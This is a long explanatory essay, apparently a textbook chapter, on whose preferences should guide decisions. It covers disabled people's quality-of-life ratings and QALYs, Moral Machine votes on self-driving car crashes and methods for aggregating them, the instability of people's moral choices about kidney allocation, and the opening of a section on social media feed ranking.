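Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were. The survey left out anyone who had died or couldn't be reached, which may have raised the 92% figure but is unlikely to explain the whole 74-point gap.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. The finding is more modest than its fame suggests, since nearly half did not. It is a paradox only if one expected nearly everyone to be miserable, and Koch (2000) denied that it was one in a commentary, *The illusion of paradox*.

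The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), distinguishes three ways people respond to an injury. They adapt when they find another way to do something, such as wheeling somewhere instead of walking. They cope when they lower their expectations and enjoy half a mile as they once enjoyed ten. They accommodate when they come to value other things instead. Only coping closely resembles the resignation that Sen described, and we can't tell from a single rating which of the three produced it.

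### Whose values health systems use

Health economists need numbers for such states to compare treatments. In a time trade-off, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a condition. Someone who answers eight gives the condition a value of 0.8. Multiplying that value by the number of years lived with the condition gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

Patients often value life with their condition more highly than the public does. In "Whose quality of life?" (2003), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson cite studies in which the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and patients valued it at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. For life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, the figures were 0.80 and 0.92. However, Dolders and colleagues (2006) pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference,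 while a later meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients did give higher values.

Many health systems nevertheless use the public's values, as NICE does when it advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. The usual argument is that members of the public pay for the service and might need any of its treatments, so they should decide what to insure against. Officials may also worry that the values of patients who have adapted to a condition will make a useful treatment look worthless. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines prefers the values of people who have the condition. The argument for this is that they know what it is like.

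Using the public's values instead of the patients' can help or harm patients, depending on the treatment. If the colostomy figures are right, sparing Ruth ten years with a colostomy is worth 10 × (1 − 0.80), or 2 QALYs, on the public's values and only 0.8 on the patients'. Keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 3.9 QALYs on the public's values and 5.6 on the patients'. So using the public's values gives more weight to preventing a condition but less to saving the lives of people who have it.

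### Barnes's objection

In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability makes people different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. She accepts that disability involves particular losses, and that a society can make disabled people's lives worse by treating them badly. Much of her evidence is what disabled people say about their own lives, which critics dismiss as adaptive.

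Barnes replies that this dismissal assumes what the critics need to prove. A gay woman in a hostile town may be happy with a life her neighbours consider unfortunate. We don't attribute her happiness to adaptation, because we don't think being gay is bad for her. If people call a wheelchair user's happiness adaptive only because they already think using a wheelchair is bad, they can't use that label to defend their belief.

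The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on Nussbaum's test without defending the relevant part of the list. The best reply, which assumes nothing about disability, is that people get used to most things, good or bad, so their contentment is weak evidence either way. Suppose that 85% of people would say they were satisfied five years after a change that was neutral for them, and 80% would say so after one that was bad. Learning that Ruth is satisfied would then multiply the odds that her change was neutral rather than bad by only 85/80, or about 1.06. These figures are invented, but researchers could test this debunking explanation.

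The objection about adaptation applies to everybody, though. Non-disabled people have also got used to their bodies (Nussbaum's example is people who no longer wish to fly), so their satisfaction would be equally poor evidence that walking matters. There is also evidence that people don't get used to everything. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in two national surveys before and after they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and largely stayed down. If satisfaction responds to what happens to people, then a disabled person's high rating is some evidence of how well their life is going. Lucas's results are also a problem for Barnes, but they don't show how much of the fall came from the disability itself and how much from losing a job or living in a town without ramps.

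A more limited reply is that a good life can still contain a real loss. The colostomy patients who gave a value of 0.92 thought their lives were worth living but would have given up some of their remaining life to be rid of the bag. Their ratings are stronger evidence against pity than for Barnes's view.

### Telling distortion from learning

Knowing how a preference formed helps less than Elster hoped. The Singur widows may have lowered their expectations without noticing, but someone who becomes paralysed may also stop missing football without noticing, and that could be healthy. People deaf from birth, like women who were always short of food, may have had no earlier preference to lose.

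Asking whether people are informed separates the two cases better. The villagers in Andhra Pradesh did not know that they were malnourished. People with spinal injuries know far more about living with them than the emergency workers did, so on this test the outsiders' preferences look doubtful. But a person can know all the relevant facts and still be resigned. Jayamma knew the conditions at the brick kiln and saw no point in protesting.

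Elster's test requires that a person was free to do otherwise. A widow who couldn't get more food and a paralysed man who couldn't walk both lacked that freedom, so the test can't rule out that their preferences are distorted, but it doesn't show that they are. The test is more useful when people have a choice. For example, some deaf adults decline cochlear implants, and necessity can't easily explain their preference.

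We could also wait until people's options widen and ask them again. After a government programme taught the women in Andhra Pradesh about health, they protested for clean water, and Nussbaum reports that they wouldn't choose to go back. This is strong evidence about their earlier contentment, although the programme changed their standards as well as their options, and people often approve of the results of a programme that persuaded them. The evidence on disability is mixed. Smith and colleagues (2006) found that people who had had their colostomies reversed placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but most current patients also remembered life before surgery, and each group may have been favouring the life it had.

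An independent standard of flourishing gives the clearest answer about the widows. Almost any account of a good life includes enough food and freedom from avoidable illness, so if the widows lacked these, their contentment doesn't show that they were doing well. For disability, the answer depends on what the standard includes. If it includes being able to walk, a man who can't walk is worse off however happy he is, but if it includes only being able to get around, he may meet it with a wheelchair and a lift. Anyone choosing between these versions needs a reason, and Barnes would want to know whether wheelchair users had been consulted.

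## Public votes on self-driving cars in the Moral Machine

The widows of Singur and the colostomy patients described their own lives, but people also have preferences about what should happen to strangers. Anyone who wants to act on those preferences has to combine the views of people who disagree. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. Some of these researchers also helped design a procedure that a car could use to follow the public's answers.

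### Thirteen crashes

In every dilemma on the site, a car's brakes have failed. Staying on course kills one group of characters and swerving kills another, and users click on the outcome they prefer. They can't choose to toss a coin or say that a difference between the groups shouldn't count.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) varied nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are features of the situation that the software randomises: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two on each of the six character factors and one entirely random. By December 2017, about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories had made nearly 40 million decisions.

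The researchers measured the average effect of age by subtracting the rate at which users spared the old from the rate at which they spared the young. The difference was 49 percentage points. Since one group always survives, users must have spared the young in about 74.5% of the dilemmas that set young against old, and the old in 25.5%. Young characters were no more likely than old ones to be in the car or crossing legally, so those features cancel out across millions of dilemmas.

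This doesn't mean that three quarters of people think a car should favour the young, because the same result could occur if most users ignored age. Suppose Ruth thinks age is irrelevant and always spares whoever is crossing legally. Because the software assigns legality at random, she will spare the young half the time. If 51% of users were like Ruth and the other 49% always spared the young, the young would survive in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5% of dilemmas, and the average effect would again be 49 points.

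### Whom people spared

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favoured people crossing legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for fit people over large people and for women over men, and even weaker ones for pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Users most often spared a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared homeless people less often than executives, and criminals less often than dogs.

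In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques calls many of these preferences "actively repugnant". She adds that the categories are a poor guide even to someone who wants to save the most useful people. Many homeless people are combat veterans, and a "criminal" may be someone with a conviction for using marijuana. A user who sees only an executive and a homeless man has almost nothing to base her choice on except whatever prejudice she has.

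Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Users in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status. Users in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for women and fit people than other users did, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

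People in countries with more economic inequality also had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people answer. If the first explanation is right, the preference resembles the contentment of the Singur widows in that unequal conditions helped produce an attitude that makes those conditions look acceptable.

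The users chose to take part and were not typical of their countries. Most of those who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education did not change the direction or order of the effects, except for the small effect concerning passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out a game about fatal crashes and people who don't.

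### The option to treat people equally

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) argued that the Moral Machine could not detect a preference for equality because it made people choose between lives. Bigman and Gray surveyed about 2,350 people in Britain and the United States, asking about one feature at a time. Half had to say which group a car should kill and which it should save. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

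People who had to choose one group to save gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this worry and run a second study, in which the third answer said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%)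 and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The wording clearly mattered, since the equality answer lost between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The original team also had unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status but not for age, where answers clearly favoured the young.

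| Feature | Forced choices | Sliders | Bigman and Gray's third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Spare women (weak) | Equal | Equal |
| Fitness | Spare the fit (weak) | Equal | Equal |
| Social status | Spare higher status | Equal | Equal |
| Age | Spare the young (strong) | Spare the young | Equal |
| Obeying the law | Spare the lawful | Spare the lawful | Depends on the wording |

One weakness of the sliders is that each started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and the pattern was the same among those who had moved the slider in question. But the starting point could still have influenced where they stopped, much as a default contribution rate influences how much people save.

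That makes the result for status more convincing, because people moved to equality from a starting point that favoured the rich. Awad and colleagues accept that the original choices may have reflected an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. The result for age is harder to interpret, since two methods that both allow equality give opposite answers. Anyone who relies on either method needs a reason to think its question is the better one.

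### A majority against a rule

Awad and colleagues compare the votes with rules for self-driving cars that the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and the public agrees. Rule 9 takes no clear position on sacrificing a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. This prohibition conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data.

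The conflict alone doesn't show whether the users or the commission were wrong. A principle of equal treatment is meant to protect people whom others would rather sacrifice, so it would be useless if a majority could override it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the example of a culture that assigns less value to members of a minority race. A survey there would measure the prejudice accurately, and a car that followed the results would act on it. Bigman and Gray similarly ask what would happen if the Moral Machine forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might well reveal a racial bias, but few would conclude that people wanted racist cars.

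But a commission can be wrong too, and votes can be evidence that it is, unless they can be explained away. The preference for executives might be explained away if users had it mainly because the site showed them nothing else to go on. The preference for children is harder to explain away, because it persisted when users could set the slider to equality. One can also argue for it without citing votes, on the grounds that an old man has already had the years that a child would lose. The commission could answer that the state should not rank its citizens' lives. Counting more votes wouldn't settle which argument is better. For the same reason, the public's agreement with Rule 7 does little to show that the rule is right.

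The votes can help the commission anticipate how the public will react to its rules. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

### Turning votes into decisions

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million decisions from 1.3 million Moral Machine users to choose what a self-driving car should do. They reasoned that philosophers have argued about moral principles for centuries without agreeing, so a machine could use an approximation based on what society thinks.

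Their method first learns a model of each voter. It describes every outcome by 23 features, such as how many girls or doctors are in the group, and gives the voter a weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score. With $x$ and $z$ as the lists of features of two outcomes and $\beta$ as the voter's list of weights, the chance that she prefers the first is

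$$P(x \text{ over } z)=\Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from the survey of what people want from life. Like that survey's model, this one treats a voter's judgements as varying only by chance around fixed weights. The next step is to average the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In a crash, the car then scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

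Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once a single model of this kind represents the whole population, any voting rule that meets some mild conditions would accept the same winner. But the averaging used to build that model already determines how disagreement is handled, and no later vote can recover which voters wanted what, so the result only appears to avoid the old argument about which voting rule is fairest.

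Noothigattu and colleagues also report that, when there were two outcomes to choose from, the averaged model agreed 98.2% of the time with a more laborious count using each voter's own model. This figure measures how little the averaging loses, not whether the individual models are right. Those models may be wrong because the typical voter made about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. They acknowledge this problem and cite later work that improves the estimates by assuming that voters resemble one another.

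They expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed voters to cancel out in the average. But, as with pension contributions, averaging would not remove a bias that most people share, such as favouring executives.

The procedure would apply only when a crash is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle what the car should do. Germany could therefore impose Rule 9 first and use the votes to decide what the rule leaves open, such as how much the number of victims should count.

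### How a minority loses

Suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people survive and 30% care only about saving the young. If we write each voter's weights as (number, youth), the majority has (1, 0), the minority has (0, 1), and the average over all voters is (0.7, 0.3). A car using the average weights has to choose between a larger group and a younger one. If the difference in number is the same size as the difference in youth, the larger group scores 0.7 and the younger group 0.3, so the car saves the larger group, as the majority prefers. It saves the younger group only if the difference in youth is more than 7/3 times the difference in number.

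How often does that happen? Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out the general answer for two groups whose members all agree with one another. They treat each group's weights as an arrow and assume that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. The minority's share of the disputes is then the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. In this example it is

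$$\frac{\arctan(0.3/0.7)}{90^\circ}=\frac{23.2^\circ}{90^\circ}\approx 26\%$$

So 30% of the voters win 26% of the disputes. The shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. If their arrows were 150 degrees apart, the same minority would win only about one in eight.

These figures hold only if everyone answers honestly. If the majority knew how its votes would be used, it could do better by pretending to prefer sparing the old. Suppose it reports weights of about (0.90, −0.43). The average weight on youth is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero, so the car's choice depends only on the number of people. The minority then loses every dispute, and no other report would help it. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such a contest reaches a point where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Users of the Moral Machine had little reason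 to vote strategically, but they would have one if a government announced that the results would control real cars.

It isn't obviously unfair for a minority to lose more often than its share of the voters would suggest. If people voted separately on each crash, a united majority of 70% would win every vote, so averaging honest answers leaves the minority better off than ordinary majority rule does. Picking a voter at random and following her preferences would give each group its exact share and give nobody a reason to lie, but many people would object to leaving such a serious matter to chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tries another approach on the Moral Machine data, keeping a separate model for each country and applying a voting rule to the models' choices over a series of decisions.

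All of these methods treat a minority the same way whatever it wants. Giving the minority a proportional share is attractive if it cares about children, but much less so if it despises the homeless. Harsanyi would have excluded malicious preferences before adding up the rest, but excluding them requires a moral judgement that no voting rule provides.

### A choice and a policy

Jaques thinks the deepest problem is that the Moral Machine asks about one crash at a time. The same program controls many cars, so in her words "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She asks us to imagine a supermarket car park where cars always swerve away from children and towards the elderly. Children could run around safely, but old people could no longer go shopping. Similarly, a user might reasonably spare a pedestrian who is crossing legally over one who isn't, but a rule that cars always do this would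 amount to the death penalty for jaywalking.

The car park example is an exaggeration if the rule applies only when a crash is unavoidable, because most cars in a car park can stop. But Jaques is right that a rule has effects that can't be seen in any single choice. Users spared the young about three times in four. If age were the only difference, a car that always picks the highest-scoring outcome would spare the young every time. Some old people would therefore lose a chance of survival that they would have had if individual users had decided each case.

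Policymakers also have options that the website left out. A city could add guardrails and better crossings to prevent some of these crashes, and Jaques suggests that leaving the outcome of the others to luck might be fairest.

In their third study, Bigman and Gray came closer to a policy question by asking 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would make decisions based only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other would also use age, sex and status. Of those asked, 89.9% chose the first car. When people judge a rule instead of a crash, they seem to agree with the German commission, though the question combined age with sex and status, so it can't show what people think about age alone.

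### Informing policy without setting it

Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not primarily determine policy, and that their sample is too unrepresentative to settle what societies want. Their position isn't entirely consistent, since they also look forward to machines that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community decides on.

*The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who all worked on the Moral Machine, gives the best case for collecting the data anyway. Suppose ethicists agreed that cars should always minimise deaths, even by sacrificing their own passengers. If buyers refused to ride in such cars, nobody would benefit from the rule. A government therefore needs to know what people will accept, whether it means to adapt the rule to their views or change their minds.

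They also defend the unrealistic dilemmas as simplified models of real trade-offs. Each manoeuvre shifts a little risk from one person to another, and over millions of miles these shifts show up in accident statistics. If one model of car killed two pedestrians for every passenger and another killed seven, regulators would have to decide whether to allow the second. They faced a similar decision over the rigid bars on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they were so dangerous to other people.

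This argument treats the votes as evidence of what people will tolerate, which is easier to defend than treating them as evidence of what is right. But the forced choices are not very good evidence of what people will tolerate either. Someone who clicks to save an executive over a homeless man might still buy a car that ignored the difference, and when Bigman and Gray asked about whole cars, most people preferred the one that ignored such differences.

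## Moral judgements about kidney allocation that change between sessions

The method for turning Moral Machine votes into a car's decisions gives each voter fixed weights and treats any variation in her answers as chance. Researchers can test that assumption by asking people the same moral question more than once. Several have done so by asking which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a choice that hospitals face.

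### Breaking ties between patients

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange looks for patients in this position who can swap donors. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms because there are far too many possible combinations to search by hand. The algorithms usually pick the set of swaps with the highest total score, and committees set the scoring rules.

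*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the public's judgements instead, but only to break ties. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two transplants will take place either way and one type B patient will go without. Which type B patient the standard algorithm chooses depends on details of the software. The new algorithm would first find the largest possible number of transplants, then use the public's ranking to choose among the ways of reaching it. It would never give up a transplant to help a favoured patient, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients with three.

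To decide which features to include, the researchers asked 100 online workers what an allocation policy should morally take into account. Age came up most often, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related habits and general health came next. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28.

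Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of the random utility model. Each kind of patient gets a score $p$, and the chance that someone chooses patient $i$ over patient $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

In their worked example, 63 of 100 people choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59, which is close but not exact because two adjustable scores can't reproduce all three percentages.

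In the survey, the young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. These scores mean that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236), not that the first patient's life is four times as important. The exact scores hardly mattered in a simulated exchange, which matched almost the same patients when the researchers used nearly equal scores in the same order instead.

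In five-year simulations, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. With the public's ranking, it matched about as many patients overall, but those ranked at the top got a match nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those where the patient has type O.

Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights on real patients. They also acknowledge that people's moral judgements are inconsistent, but their survey couldn't measure how inconsistent because each person saw each pair only once.

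### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, brought people back for up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated some of the pairs of patients. The analysis included 19 people in one study and 52 in another. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. In the larger study, three pairs divided people, and on those pairs participants gave their own usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Misclicks probably don't explain this, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

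Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study of the same kind. They planned five sessions, which turned out to be about two days apart on average, and report results for the 404 people who completed at least three valid ones. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two invented patients described by eight features:

- number of child dependents
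- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours a week the patient could work afterwards
- drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

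Two of the six cases were fairly easy. In one, seven features favoured patient B, and patient A's only advantage was five extra years of life. The other four cases required harder trade-offs. In one of these, A had waited two years longer, could work more, had no criminal record and was of normal weight. B had two more children to support, would gain five more years of life, didn't drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

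Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match her usual answer:

$$\text{response stability}=\frac{\text{times she gave her usual answer}}{\text{times she saw the comparison}}$$

(One sentence in the paper describes the opposite share, but the formula is as above.) If Ruth sees a comparison ten times and chooses A eight times, her response stability is 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who chose by tossing a coin would usually score higher, because one side tends to come up more often by luck. Their average score would be 62% over ten tosses and 66% over six.

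Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Someone answering by coin toss would do so 34% to 38% of the time, so on the hardest comparisons participants were more than half as inconsistent as if they had chosen at random.

This measure ignores the order of the answers. Ruth scores 80% if she chooses A in four sessions and then B in the fifth. She also scores 80% if she chooses B twice on scattered occasions when she is distracted. The first pattern might be a change of mind, while the second looks more like noise.

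### Comparing one session's rule with another's

The second measure uses all of a person's choices. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model that gives every feature a weight and predicts whom the person would choose. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the rate at which the two models agree, adjusted for the agreement that chance would produce:

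$$\text{model stability}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose Ruth's choices on Monday suggest she cares mostly about years of life, and her choices on Thursday suggest she cares mostly about dependents. In many comparisons, one patient has more of both, so the two models might still agree on 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. If each model picks the patient on the left half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 would mean the models always agreed.

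Model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. But someone can get a low stability score without changing her rule. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who always favoured whoever had waited longest, breaking ties by number of dependents and so on down a list. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated choices agreed only about 89% of the time, because 60 choices aren't enough to pin down a rule. Models of the same real person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 73%. Real participants therefore seem less consistent than a fixed rule, but about half of the disagreement between their sessions would have appeared even if they had followed one.

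### Why answers changed

Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more when a comparison was difficult for them, meaning that their other choices implied nearly equal scores for the two patients. People who used more features also gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to decide. In the earlier study, people also spent more time on their unusual answers than on their usual ones, so haste does not explain the changes well.

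Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise, since it is related to how people think. But the link with difficulty doesn't show this, since a random utility model with fixed weights and pure noise also predicts that people will waver most between options of nearly equal value.

Of the 404 participants, 147 were relatively stable on both measures and 153 were relatively unstable on both, with each measure split at its median. Another 49 gave relatively stable answers but had shifting models, and the remaining 55 showed the reverse pattern.

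The people with steady answers, in both groups, came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 55 with steady models used many features throughout, and their weights changed little. The 153 who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the weight they seemed to give each one changed a good deal. They also decided faster than the 55. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the 153 may judge each case afresh, or answer partly at random. Random answers could also make the weights appear to shift, because each session's weights come from only 60 choices.

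Each pattern has more than one possible explanation, and the explanation affects which answers an exchange should use:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Answers to use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer features over time | She is tired and taking shortcuts | Earlier ones |
| Fewer features over time | She has worked out what matters to her | Later ones |
| Many features, unstable answers | She hasn't formed a view yet | Future ones, after more practice |
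| Many features, unstable answers | She thinks hard about each case | Current ones, after showing her the conflicts |
| Answers vary at random | Her attention wanders | Her usual ones |

A little evidence supports the first row. At the end of the last session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers named more features than their choices seemed to depend on, by a wider margin than the others did. Someone who had decided that only years of life mattered would presumably have said so. But the difference was barely significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared how people ranked the features.

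Unstable answers are also harder to predict. Depending on the method, models made errors 5 to 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can fully predict someone who answers partly at random. For the least stable people, errors also tended to increase the further a choice was from the session used to train the model. An exchange that surveyed people only once would therefore represent some participants much better than others, and would represent those who try to weigh everything worst. As with the Moral Machine votes, averaging people's answers would not remove a shift that most of them share, such as one caused by tiredness.

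### What people say while they choose

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they made three such choices, and learned several things that a record of choices leaves out.

Many people simplified the problem before solving it. Some ignored small differences or treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, so that a parent of one and a parent of two counted the same. Others cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years, having been told that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Suppose Ruth follows this rule. She ignores the difference between waiting one year and four, but cares a lot about the difference between four and seven. A model that gives each year the same weight treats the two differences as equal. Its estimate of the weight she gives to waiting time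 will therefore depend on which patients she sees, and she may look as though she has changed her mind even though she is following the same rule.

When the choice was hard, some participants counted points for each patient, while others relied on a single feature. One felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. Another felt just as undecided between the same two patients but chose the other, who would gain more years of life. A data set of their choices would not show that either participant had been undecided.

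Six of the 20 participants said they were unsure of their judgements. One made a choice but said she "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards. Some wanted more information about the patients. People who guess the missing details differently on different days will give different answers even if their values haven't changed.

Four people changed their opinions as they talked. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided that it was a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because the person had found a reason they had overlooked in their first answer.

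People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some participants favoured a light drinker because they expected a heavy drinker to take poor care of the new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health deserved less priority. Learning that the heavy drinker had been sober for years should change the first group's answer but perhaps not the second's. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, people counted heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer in remission, but we can't tell from their choices which of these reasons they had.

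Twenty interviewees are too few to show how common each habit is. People also sometimes invent reasons for a choice they made by instinct, and talking to an interviewer may create new opinions.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that a system meant to follow people's moral preferences should respect legitimate changes, which come from experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from things like fatigue and lapses of attention. The distinction makes sense in clear cases. Ruth's new answer should replace her old one if she realises that she has been ignoring patients' children, but not if she has misread a number.

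The distinction leaves out indifference, which Boerstler and colleagues discuss. If Ruth thinks two patients have equally strong claims, she can choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing her mind or making an error. A kidney exchange shouldn't conclude from her Thursday answer that B deserves the kidney more.

"Legitimate" also conflates how a change came about with whether it was for the better. Ruth might reflect for a week and come to believe that people with criminal records deserve no help. She would have changed her view in a respectable way and would probably stand by it, but that doesn't make the new view right. A steady answer doesn't show that someone has thought well either, since a person who always picks the younger patient without reading further will have perfect response stability.

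The timing of the answers can help to draw the distinction, because it separates a lasting shift from scattered lapses. It might also help to separate learning from tiredness. If Ruth uses fewer features towards the end of each session but starts the next with her full set, tiredness is the likelier cause. If she keeps the simpler rule after two days' rest, she may have learned something, though she may equally have grown bored with the study. But her choices can't show which answers were mistakes, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, the same behaviour fits different combinations of aims and errors. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. A longer record of choices wouldn't settle that either.

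Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons as well as their choices. Researchers would need to test those reasons. If Ruth says she now gives more weight to years of life because she has realised how young some patients' children are, only her answers about parents of young children should change. Researchers could also give a random half of the participants shorter sessions, to see whether this slows the drift towards simpler rules. They could give a separately chosen random half a doctor's account of what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, to see how much of the wavering comes from guesswork.

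The most direct approach would be to show Ruth her conflicting answers when she is rested and ask which she stands by. Her reply would be evidence of a preference she endorses, provided it didn't depend on which answer she saw first. She might also say that she can't choose between the two patients. The surveys forced her to pick one, but a kidney exchange that is only breaking a tie could accept that answer and toss a coin.

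## What social media users click and what they say they want

A researcher can show Ruth her conflicting answers about kidney patients and ask which she stands by. Social media companies rarely ask such questions, and instead decide what to show her next based on what she clicks, how long she watches and whom she argues with. Several groups of researchers have compared what users are shown this way with what they say they want to see.

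### How a feed turns clicks into a ranking

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how a platform fills a feed, the stream of posts that a user scrolls through. Software removes posts that break the platform's rules, narrows the rest down to about 500 that might interest the user, and gives each of these a score. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

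$$\begin{aligned}\text{score}={}&P(\text{like})+3P(\text{comment})+10P(\text{share})+4T\\&-6P(\text{fake account})-7P(\text{low-quality news})-10P(\text{clickbait})\end{aligned}$$

Each $P$ is a predicted probability, and $T$ is the time the user will probably spend looking at the post. The top line predicts engagement, meaning the reactions a platform can record. The bottom line lowers the score of posts that are probably junk, so the score doesn't depend only on engagement.

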